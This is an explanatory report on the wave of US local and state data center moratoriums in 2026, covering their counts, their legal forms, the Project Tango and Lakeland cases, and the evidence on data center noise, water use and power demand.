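# Noise, water, power and electricity prices: the grievances behind the August 2026 data center moratoriums, and the evidence for them

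## What is a data center moratorium, and how widespread were they by August 2026?

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt by a local or state government on accepting or approving applications for new data centers. Few places in the United States had one before 2025. By the start of August 2026, several hundred towns, cities and counties did, and the governors of New York and Texas had stopped some approvals statewide. Residents and officials cited noise, water use and rising power bills, among other reasons.

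### Power, heat and generators

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers, called servers, and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that about 3,000 were operating in the United States and some 700 more were under construction. The largest, called hyperscale data centers, are campuses built by or for a major cloud or AI company, and they draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a steady load of 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

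Older data centers mostly store files and answer web requests, using general-purpose processors that sit idle much of the time. A cabinet, or rack, of these servers typically draws 5 to 10 kilowatts. Training and running AI models requires enormous numbers of simultaneous multiplications, and the chips that do this work draw around a kilowatt each. They also exchange data constantly, so engineers pack dozens of them close together, and a rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts. A training run keeps thousands of these chips busy for weeks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecast that computing equipment in the world's data centers would need 96 gigawatts by 2026, up from 49 in 2023, with AI using about 40 of the 96.

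Nearly all of that power turns into heat, because processors do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. A 100 MW load gives off as much heat as 67,000 portable heaters running day and night, and the chips would shut down within minutes without cooling.

Air cooling is the oldest way to remove heat from a data center. Fans blow cool air through the racks, and a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) or a bank of outdoor radiators passes the heat to the air outside. This uses little or no water on site but a good deal of electricity, especially in hot weather, and the outdoor fans and compressors make noise.

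Evaporative cooling transfers a data center's heat to water, which trickles through a stream of air in a cooling tower. Part of the water evaporates, taking heat with it. Each litre that evaporates removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW facility that shed all its heat this way would lose more than 900,000 gallons a day. Many sites evaporate much less because the outside air is cool enough to remove the heat for part of the year. Evaporative cooling lowers a site's electricity bill. The evaporated water counts as water consumption, while withdrawal is all the water a site takes, including what it later returns.

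Closed-loop liquid cooling circulates water or another coolant through sealed pipes and metal plates that sit on the chips. The densest AI racks need some form of liquid cooling because air can't easily remove that much heat from one cabinet. "Closed" describes only the indoor circuit, and the heat still has to leave the building, through either dry radiators with fans or an evaporative tower. Because a tower consumes water, a town can't tell from a developer's promise of a closed loop how much water the site will use.

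Data centers also use generators, in two ways. Backup generators, most of which burn diesel, sit idle nearly all year. When the grid fails, batteries carry the load for the first seconds or minutes while the generators start. Operators also run the generators briefly at intervals to test them.

On-site generation means turbines or engines that supply a data center's everyday power, usually from natural gas. Developers use it to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Stan (2026) reports in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* that Amazon, for example, is backing a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, with permits for up to 7.65 gigawatts, to run one campus off the grid. On-site generators may run for thousands of hours a year, so the amount of exhaust behind a complaint about "generators" depends heavily on whether it refers to these or to backup generators.

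### What a moratorium stops, and for how long

During a moratorium, the planning office stops taking or processing applications. The one in Edmond, Oklahoma, covers rezoning and building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center in the city (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A moratorium may exempt existing projects, as Charlotte, North Carolina, did when its council voted unanimously in June for a 150-day pause (Route Fifty, 2026, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*). Some governments also set a size threshold. Montgomery County, Maryland, stopped permits for 18 months for facilities that demand 25 MW or more (S&P Global, 2026).

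Most local moratoriums on new development run 6 to 12 months, according to Bommarito's open dataset *Moratorium Nation* (2026). For data centers, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 18 months, with 12 the most common first term. California cities can pass a 45-day emergency moratorium and extend it to about two years, while Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one in August that lasts through 2031, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

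Officials mostly say they want time to write rules. They have many existing guides to work from. Jackson and Bernard (2026) drew on 17 public guides for local governments in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. One of these, from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, lists questions to ask a developer and warns that an application for a "technology park" may actually be for a data center. Once a council has adopted standards on siting, noise and water use, it can lift the pause or let it lapse. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* advises developers that those standards may matter more to them than the pause. Social Circle, Georgia, adopted standards and ended its pause. DeKalb County, also in Georgia, instead extended its moratorium through March 2027 and cannot lift it before a study review.

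A ban has no end date. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one. It was the first in the country to pass by public vote, according to McGuireWoods (2026), and only another public vote can undo it. A zoning rule allows data centers under certain conditions. Loudoun County, Virginia, used to treat them as a "by-right" use, which a developer could build without special permission. It is one of several counties that now require a special permit, with site assessments, noise studies and public hearings, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Anchorage chose conditional permits instead of a moratorium.

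These categories overlap in practice. Warrenton, Virginia, removed data centers from its list of permitted uses, a zoning change that has the effect of a ban. Repeatedly renewing a pause while a study remains unfinished has nearly the same effect, and Adhikari found 25 jurisdictions that had extended a moratorium at least once in 2026. By contrast, Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost as soon as a developer sued, and Hill County, Texas, dropped its own after a $100 million lawsuit. Commissioners in nearby Hood County twice declined to adopt a moratorium because they doubted their authority to do so, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

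### How many there were

The Information, a technology news site, counted more than 500 active local bans, temporary and permanent, at the start of August. Its tracker had listed just over 300 in late June, and towns and counties passed more than 150 in July alone, many of them at emergency meetings. Those two figures add up to a little under 500, so part of the rise may be older bans that the reporters found late. Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, reached a similar total by counting laws. According to Stan, Heatmap found more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them since June 1.

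Other counts from the same months are far lower. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted "at least 100" localities in late July. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* cites its writer's own dashboard, which showed 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by the time Texas had acted.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
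| Heatmap News, in Stan | early August 2026 | restrictive local laws | 530+ |
| The Information | start of August | active local bans, temporary or permanent | 500+ |
| GatherGov, in Adhikari | January to early September | jurisdictions that adopted or extended a moratorium in 2026 | 295 |
| Interconnected | summer | active local moratoriums | 183 |
| *Moratorium Nation* | April | moratoriums in force, including those on solar, wind, batteries and crypto mining | 148 |
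| Brookings | July 28 | localities that had approved a pause | 100+ |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | attempts at a moratorium or ban, including failed ones | 76 |

Much of the difference between counts comes from definitions. A count of laws can exceed a count of places. Rio Grande County, Colorado, for example, passed a one-year moratorium and a separate ban on hyperscale facilities in a single action. GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings, looked only at 2026, so it would miss a moratorium that a Georgia county adopted in 2025 and didn't change afterward. It also advertises a larger count of 632 jurisdictions that "hit pause", but more than half of those had only introduced a measure or asked staff to study one.

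The rest comes from how thoroughly each group searched. No central register exists. The Information's reporters went through thousands of legal documents and local news reports, whereas the League of Cities does not present its list as complete. *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, from the cooling company Iceotope, reports that its writer's tracker recorded 42 local bans between June 2 and July 29. The Information found well over 150 in the same period. A count is much more likely to miss a small town's ordinance than to include one that doesn't exist, so the higher totals are probably closer to the number of places with some restriction. They are a poor estimate of how many places had banned data centers permanently, because most of the local measures were pauses while officials wrote standards, as Aton (2026) reported on August 5 in *Coming to a county near you*.

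No tracker appears to have published a separate total for August. Known adoptions that month include those in Harpersville, Alabama, on August 3 and Independence County on August 10, and GatherGov found that mentions of moratoriums in public meetings rose every month through August. Eight more jurisdictions approved moratoriums in one week of mid-September, according to Urbano (2026) in the trade newsletter *Data Centers*. That is a slower pace than The Information's for July, but the two counts differ in coverage, so the gap may mean little.

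There is no later figure on the same basis as the August ones. In October SemiAnalysis used a list of more than 300 moratoriums to estimate how much construction they were holding up. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, moratoriums would probably delay 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, excluding the Texas pause. Most of them did not apply to the actual projects because of the projects' sites, permits or timing. Geography may be part of the reason, since the bans cluster in metropolitan areas while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones, as Tilton (2026) observed in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*. Political opposition has continued, however. By November 4 voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and chosen tighter control in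 46 of them, according to Greenwood. On November 9 Edmond's council extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027.

### The states and Washington

On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to one year. Hochul wants to use that time to develop regulations that protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment, and the order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to identify possible rules. Maine's legislature had earlier voted to bar permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because it made no exception for a $550 million project on an old industrial site in the town of Jay.

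In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to approve no data centers until they had audited the projects seeking a grid connection, according to Tom's Guide's *The AI boom just hit a wall*. The directive has no fixed end date and does not rest on a new statute, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, dismissed it as "all hat and no cattle". Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) nonetheless counted it in September as one of two full statewide blocks. At least fifteen other states had moratorium bills pending or in preparation, but few had much chance of passing soon.

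At the federal level, President Trump has signed orders to speed up data center construction, and at a White House event in the summer he urged mayors and governors to welcome the projects. But the federal government has limited means of overruling a county because local governments hold much of the power over approvals, as the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains in its advice to campaigners. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on AI data centers above 20 MW, which has gained little support in Congress.

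A vote for a moratorium is a political decision and does not show that the harm behind it is real. Harpersville had received no proposals when its council acted, though developers had approached its neighbours. Adhikari found 88 jurisdictions whose meeting records point to another place's moratorium as the model or trigger. California law, however, requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare for an emergency moratorium. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center sued Imperial County, arguing that local opposition cannot meet that test. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to name the irreparable harm. A ruling has since reportedly struck down the moratorium.

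Good measurements would help both sides in such a case, but few exist. According to Brookings, researchers' estimates vary widely because companies keep their construction and operating data private. In March 2026 the federal government began pilot surveys of data centers' electricity use, on-site generation and cooling, but the mandatory nationwide survey was still pending in May, according to Nixon Peabody (2026).

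## What did residents and officials object to in August 2026?

In the Florida and Georgia communities that took up moratoriums in August 2026, residents and officials objected most often to large data centers' noise, water use and electricity demand. Power bills were a major concern in Lakeland, a Florida city that owns its electric utility. In Palm Beach County, people fighting one particular campus talked more about its noise, its water use and how close it was to a school. Some also resented how little they could find out about the project.

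### A state with no hyperscale data center

Florida had more than 100 data centers in early August, but none was hyperscale, according to WPTV, a television station in West Palm Beach. Its reporter therefore turned to residents of other states, including neighbors of a facility in Dowagiac, Michigan, who complained of constant fan noise. The station also interviewed Mehran Basiratmand, a Florida Atlantic University official who once chaired the policy board of Florida's largest data center. He said that noise, water consumption and the effect on electricity were "creating a lot of concerns", and agreed that the concerns were legitimate. However, the center whose board he chaired was not hyperscale, and the story includes no measurements of sound, water or power at any site.

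Palm Beach County Commissioner Maria Sachs voted against the county's largest data center proposal in July because none of the developer's experts could compare it with the 120 or so data centers already in Florida, Brutus (2026) reported in *'Not compatible'* for the public radio station WLRN.

### Project Tango

That proposal was Project Tango, a campus of data centers and warehouses on about 203 acres beside Southern Boulevard, in the west of the county. The developer, PBA Holdings, wanted to build almost 3.6 million square feet, according to Palm Beach County's *Zoning Application Staff Report* (2026). Warehouses would take up 2.35 million square feet, data centers 1.03 million and utility buildings 216,000. Brutus put the projected load at 600 MW, which, if drawn continuously, is roughly the electricity used by 480,000 homes. The developers valued the plans at $34.5 billion, which would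 have made the site by far the county's most valuable property, according to Stet News' *County denial could bolster behind-scenes case against AI data center* (2026).

The site is near Arden, a community of 2,300 homes, and Saddle View Elementary School, which is roughly 900 to 1,200 feet away. According to county staff, the nearest residential land is about 1,150 feet from the site, across a wildlife corridor, a canal and a wide berm.

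Staff also summarized the public's objections at two hearings of the Zoning Commission, which advises the county commissioners. In December 2025, opponents filed twelve comment cards citing noise, water, traffic, property values, chemical fumes and the effect of noise on children at the school. On July 2, 2026, they filed 51 cards. Speakers that day also raised low-frequency sound, round-the-clock operation, saltwater getting into drinking water, heat, fire, the cost of homeowners' insurance and a bald eagle nest near the site. Neither summary mentions electricity bills. Staff may have left out some complaints, but it seems unlikely that most people came because of bills.

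Opposition grew even though the data center had shrunk. In December the Zoning Commission recommended approval by 7-2, on condition that the developer control the sound. In April PBA Holdings cut the data center from 1.79 million to 1.03 million square feet and added warehouse space. In July the commission recommended denial by 6-0, according to Palm Beach County's *Zoning Commission Public Hearing Result List* (2026).

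Much of the argument was about whether the project was a "light industrial" use, the only kind the county's growth plan allows on the site. The plan defines these as uses whose noise, fumes and other effects typically stay within the property. Planners had long put data centers in this category because the work takes place indoors. Opponents replied that the county had an ordinary server farm in mind when it approved the site in 2016, and that a hyperscale AI campus is heavy industry. The noise dispute was therefore also about whether the county could lawfully approve the project.

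Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that represented a local residents' alliance, argued that if an AI data center counted as light industry here, owners of other land with the same zoning could build one with only staff approval.

The two sides' noise forecasts differed widely. PBA Holdings' studies predicted that the hum would stay below 60 to 65 dBC, their stated threshold for disturbing sleep. The dBC scale gives low-frequency sound much more weight than the more familiar dBA scale does. Santiago Lattanzio, who reviewed the studies independently, found that the acoustic model included only five fans and five chillers, although the campus would need about 180 cooling modules. If each module were as loud as one of the modeled chillers and equally far away, increasing the number from 5 to 180 would raise the level by about 16 decibels, which most people would hear as roughly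 three times as loud. Real modules would differ in size and distance, and Lattanzio complained that the developer had not guaranteed any particular equipment. Neither side based its forecast on measurements at a comparable site.

The developer, PBA Holdings, promised a closed-loop system that would need 100,000 gallons of drinking water a day. A 600 MW campus that shed all its heat by evaporation would lose more than 5 million gallons a day, so the promise is plausible only if dry radiators remove nearly all the heat. Keeping water use low would therefore require more fans, which the neighbors expected to hear.

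The developer also offered to move cooling systems indoors, place the louder machines away from homes, use the utility buildings as sound barriers and pay for a noise expert to advise the county. It agreed to haul used cooling water off the site and to keep data centers at least 850 feet from the eastern boundary. Its water expert, Christopher Ollson, testified that the drained water would contain no PFAS, long-lasting chemicals linked to cancer. County planners recommended approval with these and other conditions.

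The county commissioners rejected the project 5-1 on July 15, after a hearing of more than 11 hours. Vice Mayor Marci Woodward said the campus was incompatible with the growth plan and needed too many special conditions. Maria Marino, who cast the only vote in favor, pointed out that PBA Holdings had accepted all the conditions and that the project would replace existing asphalt and concrete plants. Mayor Sara Baxter, whose district includes the site, did not vote because she had already publicly opposed the project.

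The rejection did not end the project. *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that commissioners denied it "without prejudice", so the developer may apply again. The property also kept its existing rights to 2.02 million square feet of development, and its two owners could ask county staff for permission to use that space for data centers without a public hearing or a vote. In October staff approved nearly 700,000 square feet of data center space there, more than three times the earlier allowance (Hoffman, 2026, *Palm Beach County said no to Project Tango expansion*). The figure matches an application on Palm Beach County's *Project Tango* page for three data center buildings with 698,000 square feet of computing space.

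### Palm Beach County's moratorium

The county began work on a moratorium a week before it rejected Project Tango. On July 7 commissioners voted 6-1 to have staff draft one and 5-2 to stop accepting new applications in the meantime, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County pumps breaks on data center proposals* (2026). Baxter, who introduced both measures, said the county needed more time to understand data centers' long-term effects on infrastructure and neighborhoods. Developers who had already applied, including both owners of the Tango site, could continue.

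News outlets described the August vote differently. Brutus (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt*, reported that commissioners voted 7-0 on August 27 "to enact" the moratorium, but also mentioned a second hearing in September. WPTV's *Palm Beach County commissioners give initial approval to 1 year moratorium* called the vote a first reading but placed it on Tuesday. Palm Beach County's *Zoning Public Hearing Agenda* (2026) lists a first reading on Thursday, August 27, and schedules adoption for September 24, so the August vote was preliminary. Dorsainvil (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, reported that commissioners adopted the moratorium unanimously on September 24. Whether the August vote was preliminary or final mattered little to developers, who had been unable to file new applications since July.

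Palm Beach County's moratorium lasts up to a year and covers any site with a data center and an expected peak load of 50 MW or more. The county took that threshold from a new state law that confirms local governments' power to regulate very large electricity customers. The county's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) attributes the pause to "noise, water and electrical power consumption, water disposal, compatibility and other environmental considerations". Staff wrote that they had already identified significant impacts of these kinds, and that recent applications had shown that the zoning code was inadequate. But the report contains no data from an operating data center. Staff estimated that the moratorium will stop about two businesses a year from applying.

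A member of the Zoning Commission voted against the draft on August 6, and the commission worried that a developer could apply for slightly less than 50 MW. Other Florida counties had already set much lower thresholds. Pasco County's pause starts at 2.5 MW and Bay County's at 5 MW, while the pauses in Clay, Nassau, Jackson and Citrus counties have no minimum. Miami-Dade County has paused all data centers until it passes an ordinance to regulate them.

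In August commissioners also discussed permanent rules, which might include a cap of 50 MW per facility, limits on water, noise and heat, and a requirement to disclose who would operate a data center. They also wanted companies to commit to dismantling a site if it closed or they went bankrupt, so that taxpayers would not pay for the work.

Martin County, just to the north, followed on October 27, voting 4-0 for a moratorium of up to a year. Residents had spoken against a data center proposed for western Kanner Highway, saying it was too close to homes and schools, and others wanted more study of the effects. The moratorium does not stop that project because its developer applied before an earlier preliminary vote, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

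### Lakeland and its electric utility

Lakeland, between Tampa and Orlando, adopted a one-year moratorium on August 3 by a vote of 4-3. The controversy began with Project Swan, a plan for a 600,000-square-foot data center in the west of the city. Its developer, Tyler Lohmiller of Ryan Companies, told commissioners in July, "It's not an AI data center", according to LkldNow's *Data center moratorium draws crowd and Lakeland revises hearing dates*. All 16 people who spoke on August 3 still wanted a pause or stronger protections, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026). They raised concerns about utility rates, water, noise, backup generators, fire, farmland and the small number of permanent jobs.

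All three commissioners who voted no said they supported a pause, but they thought this one was too broad because it covered data centers of every size. Ashley Troutman wanted smaller proposals to go through normal review while the city studied the biggest power users. Stephanie Madden thought some small data centers could reuse empty warehouses and bring fewer trucks than a distribution center would. The city attorney, Palmer Davis, replied that the development code doesn't list data centers as a permitted use, so staff already considered them prohibited. Davis added that the code gave staff no clear basis for approving a small one and refusing a large one.

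Electricity costs were a more prominent concern in Lakeland than in Palm Beach County, where a private company, Florida Power & Light, has a large power plant beside the Tango site. Lakeland's residents own their utility, Lakeland Electric, so the city must decide who pays for a new substation. The utility has little experience with such large customers. Its biggest customer on a single meter, a complex owned by the supermarket chain Publix, uses about 18 MW, and the only data center it knows of uses less than half a megawatt. A 50 MW customer would need nearly three times as much power as the Publix complex.

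Scott Bishop, acting general manager of Lakeland Electric, supported the moratorium because it would allow time to write policies on who pays for new equipment, what happens if a developer cancels, and how to protect other customers from the cost. City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026) directs staff to study "protection against cost shifting to other utility customers". It also applies to projects outside the city that would use its electricity or water. The city doesn't control land use there, but nearly 70% of the utility's service area is outside the city limits.

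These concerns were about possible effects, since Lakeland had no large data center whose effect on bills anyone could check. The ordinance's findings likewise refer to the "potential" for substantial demands on utilities and to effects that data centers "may" have.

### Savannah and other August decisions

The city council of Savannah, Georgia, had a data center moratorium up for adoption on August 27, according to the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). The measure would pause data centers of 10 MW or more for 155 days, with one possible 60-day extension. It would also stop owners from converting warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers of any size. The city had seen growing interest in such conversions and did not want to lose industrial buildings that could house other employers.

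The City of Savannah's text presents the harms as established facts. It describes large data centers as needing "extraordinary" amounts of water, often millions of gallons a day, and as making continuous high- and low-frequency noise. It also cites strain on the grid, waste heat, diesel generator exhaust and heavy construction traffic. At least the water claim doesn't fit the smaller facilities that the ordinance would also stop. A 10 MW data center that got rid of all its heat by evaporation would lose a little under 100,000 gallons a day, and a data center would need more than 200 MW to lose two million. The claim could be true of a very large campus with evaporative cooling.

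The city claims to have evidence in the form of "infrastructure capacity assessments, utility service reports, and professional planning analysis". But the ordinance doesn't identify any of these documents, and it orders a new study of whether the water, sewer, power and road systems have enough capacity. The firm wording may have a legal purpose. The same passage cites a Georgia Supreme Court decision and states that the evidence meets that decision's standard, and several other findings also address possible lawsuits.

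The table compares the reasons given in these places. It also includes Flagler County, on Florida's northeast coast, where commissioners gave final approval on August 3 to a moratorium, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

| Place | Date (2026) | Vote and length | Reasons stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagler County, Florida | August 3 | Unanimous; one year | Time to research the industry and write zoning rules |
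| Lakeland, Florida | August 3 | 4-3; one year | No specific rules in the city code; possible effects on electricity, water, roads, neighbors, the environment and public safety |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | August 27 (first reading), September 24 (adoption) | 7-0, then unanimous; up to one year | Noise, water and power consumption, water disposal, compatibility with neighbors |
| Savannah, Georgia | August 27 | On the agenda for adoption; 155 days | Water, grid strain, noise, heat, generator exhaust, traffic, loss of industrial buildings |
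| Martin County, Florida | October 27 | 4-0; up to one year | Residents cited closeness to homes and schools and a need for more study |

Officials most often cited a lack of suitable zoning rules, which is also the easiest reason to verify because zoning codes are public. Lakeland, Palm Beach County and Savannah all pointed out that their codes had no standards written for large data centers. That is a good reason for a council to want time, whether or not the feared noise or water shortages would occur.

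Two other Florida governments took first steps in August. On August 5, commissioners in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, told staff to draft a moratorium on AI data centers. It may not begin until after October 1, 2027, according to Hillsborough County (2026). At the same meeting, the commissioners asked for a report on how the county manages demand from development that uses a lot of water.

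In North Port, south of Sarasota, hundreds of people attended a hearing on August 31, and most of those who commented opposed data centers. Doleatto (2026) reported in *Data Debate* that the city commission voted 4-1 to give preliminary approval to an 18-month pause, which would also delay final approval of a pending 896,000-square-foot project. Demetrius Petrow voted no because the city would keep reviewing that project during the pause, and Petrow wanted the review to stop entirely. Like the three dissenters in Lakeland, Petrow supported a pause but objected to the terms of this one.

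### Complaints about secrecy

At the August 27 hearing in Palm Beach County, Commissioner Sachs complained that commissioners had not known who was behind Project Tango. "I think it's important who owns the damn thing," Sachs said. Others raised national security. County records name PBA Holdings as the applicant and list the owners of the land, so Brutus was not quite right to describe the applicant as completely anonymous. But the public did not know which company would run the data center, and the disclosure rule that commissioners discussed would apply to the operator or end user.

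The county may not be able to impose such a rule. Florida law lets developers remain anonymous for up to a year while they negotiate business deals, and staff warned that requiring earlier disclosure of ownership could conflict with that law. Developers and economic development officials generally defend confidentiality because a company that reveals its plans may face higher land prices or alert competitors. Those reasons are strongest before a developer has secured a site and weaker once the county is holding public hearings on it.

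Residents also complained about the process. At the July 2 hearing, one objection was that a non-disclosure agreement denied people due process by preventing them from asking questions. Another, in December, was that the project was on the consent agenda, which boards normally use to approve routine items together without discussion. The Zoning Commission later moved it off that agenda. According to Stet News, the owner tried to win two crucial approvals in less than a week that month, but Arden residents learned of the plans and forced a delay. The later staff reviews also took place without public testimony.

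A lack of information made the other disputes harder to resolve. Without a named operator or a firm list of equipment, an outside engineer could not properly check the noise forecast, and Lattanzio criticized the developer for this. However, the ordinances in Palm Beach County, Lakeland and Savannah do not list secrecy as a reason for a pause, possibly because they rest on local land-use powers, which concern a building's effects on its surroundings more than who occupies it. *Palm Beach County rethinks data center rules* (Brutus, 2026) reports that transparency was still part of the debate in late October as the county reconsidered its rules.

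### National opinion

People who attend hearings are rarely a representative sample, but opposition was also widespread nationally. In a University of Pennsylvania study that WPTV reported on in August, about 60% of Americans opposed having data centers built in their communities, a significant increase from earlier in 2026.

That result cannot show whether data centers raise bills or disturb their neighbors. Most Americans do not live beside a large one, and Florida had no hyperscale facilities. Most respondents must therefore have formed their opinions about noise or water from news reports, campaigns or other people's accounts.

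## How loud are operating data centers, and does the noise harm neighbours?

Several operating data centers make a hum or whine that neighbors can hear indoors, and a 2025 test in Prince William County, Virginia, found that an Amazon complex exceeded the local noise limit. There is little evidence beyond such cases. In *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Harvard researchers Bray and Dominici (2026) searched for peer-reviewed measurements of noise from any named hyperscale site in the United States and found essentially none. They also found no study of whether such noise makes neighbors ill.

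### Where the noise comes from

Fans make most of the everyday noise, and they run day and night because the computers do. The big outdoor fans on chillers and cooling towers emit most of their sound between 63 and 250 hertz (Hz), which is fairly deep, below middle C on a piano (about 262 Hz).

A fan also produces a tone. Each blade sends out a pulse of pressure as it passes, so the tone's frequency is the number of blades times the number of turns per second. A six-blade fan at 1,180 revolutions per minute turns 19.67 times a second, which produces a 118 Hz hum, just over an octave below middle C. Acoustic consultants studying a data center near Williston, North Dakota, found a 118 Hz tone in the audio of a broadcast and inferred that it came from six-blade fans running at about that speed.

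Transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, hum at nearly the same pitch as the fan. Alternating current makes a transformer's steel core change shape slightly 120 times a second, which produces a tone at 120 Hz and others at 240 and 360 Hz. An investigator needs a frequency analysis accurate to about 1 Hz to tell the two sources apart.

Backup generators can be much louder than either at close range, but they run only during tests and outages. Bray and Dominici categorize sites with continuously running turbines separately because those sites sound more like power plants.

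### What a decibel figure means

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Two identical machines side by side are 3 decibels louder than one. In open air, the sound level from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

A decibel figure means little without a distance. Consultants at a Microsoft data center in Australia measured 75 to 77 dBA one meter from an enclosed backup generator, and 52 to 58 dBA at 20 to 60 meters. Engineers also rate machines by "sound power level", which is the total sound a machine emits. It is also given in decibels, but it is different from the level people hear. A fan with a sound power level of 110 decibels would produce about 62 decibels at 100 meters over hard ground.

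The reading also depends on the decibel scale. The dBA scale subtracts from low frequencies because people hear deep sounds less well than high ones. At 125 Hz, the standard frequency closest to the fan tone, it subtracts 16 decibels. A 60-decibel hum at that frequency reads about 44 on the dBA scale but 60 on the dBC scale, which subtracts almost nothing there. Under a limit of 55 dBA, the hum could therefore reach about 71 decibels.

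Walls and windows block deep sound much less than high-pitched sound, so a hum may be the main sound left in a bedroom at night. Outdoor sound barriers also block deep sound less well. A steady tone tends to annoy people more than broadband noise, such as rushing air, at the same level, and standard assessment methods add 3 to 6 decibels to the reading to account for this. Most current American noise ordinances rely on dBA.

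Under a German standard, a quick check for low-frequency noise is whether the dBC reading exceeds the dBA reading by about 20 decibels. But a pure tone at 125 Hz produces a difference of only 16 decibels, so even this check may miss a typical fan hum. Bray and Dominici recommend recording the full spectrum, but also keeping dBA because nearly all research on noise and health uses it.

### The public readings

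Bray and Dominici searched research databases through July 2026, along with court filings, government records, company publications and news archives. They graded each noise reading by its source, and none received the top grade, which was reserved for peer-reviewed measurements made with calibrated precision instruments. The best-documented American cases rely on residents' consumer meters, local officials' spot checks and consultants' models.

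| Site | Reported sound | Who measured, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, beside Great Oak, Virginia | About 58–65 dBA before a fan retrofit and 48–55 dBA after; tones at 70–140 Hz | Mostly residents, near their homes |
| xAI, Southaven, Mississippi | 39–70 dBA; plaintiffs allege more than 70 | The mayor, residents and a television station, at various places |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51–53 dBA | A county supervisor, at a residential property line |
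| CyrusOne, Chandler, Arizona | About 45–50 decibels; tone at 630–1,000 Hz | A city official's figure for the area around data centers |
| Atlas Power, near Williston, North Dakota | Tone at 118 Hz; levels in dispute | Consultants, from broadcast audio; residents with their own meters |
| Microsoft, Kemps Creek, Australia | 75–77 dBA one meter from a generator; 56 dBA two meters from a transformer | Consultants with calibrated meters, beside the equipment |

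The individual readings run from 39 to above 70 dBA, but this is not the range of noise at people's homes, because observers took some readings next to a machine and others in a garden, and recorded either a momentary peak or an average over hours. Few measured the background sound that would remain with the data center switched off. The readings that the mayor of Southaven reported around one project span nearly the whole range, from 39 to 70 dBA.

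The noise at Southaven comes from gas turbines that power xAI's computers in the Memphis area. According to Crowell & Moring's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs*, residents who sued in June 2026 said the number of turbines had grown from three to 57 in less than a year, and they want to represent more than 10,000 people. Neighbors describe a high-pitched whine and a low rumble. The mayor reported in May that xAI was complying with the city's requests to reduce the noise, but residents disagreed. A television station's spot checks had ranged from 42 to 65 dBA, so people in different places could honestly give different accounts of the noise.

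Unlike the deep hums elsewhere, the tone in Chandler lay between 630 and 1,000 Hz, where the dBA scale subtracts at most 2 decibels. An ordinary meter would have registered it almost in full, but a single overall reading doesn't show that the sound is a tone.

Microsoft's Australian survey is the most careful of the group. The company commissioned it to meet the state's planning approval, and the consultants published noise levels for each type of equipment. Even they could not isolate the data center's sound at the nearest homes, because traffic and other industry were louder there. They also tested the generators without an electrical load, and generators are usually louder when supplying power.

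The record also leaves out quiet sites, because reporters and officials usually take readings after somebody complains. Only a handful of the roughly 3,000 data centers operating in the United States appear in the table. Most of the others may be quiet or may simply not have been measured. Sites run by Google, Meta and Oracle are almost entirely missing, so the companies can't be ranked.

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, give a narrower range of 40 to 59 dBA for reported noise levels in nearby communities. They too describe the evidence as limited and mostly specific to single sites.

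### Great Oak before and after the retrofit

Great Oak, a subdivision of 291 homes in Prince William County, is about 600 feet from four single-story Amazon buildings on Tanner Way. Browne (2024), in *AWS Data Center (Tanner Way) Impacts on Great Oak*, counted 424 exhaust fans and 88 backup diesel generators on the campus, which has a 192 MW substation. Dale Browne heads the homeowners' association and has led its campaign, but a county presentation later gave the same number of fans, according to IBTimes UK's *Virginia Neighbours Are Sealing Windows With Mattresses Against A Data Centre*.

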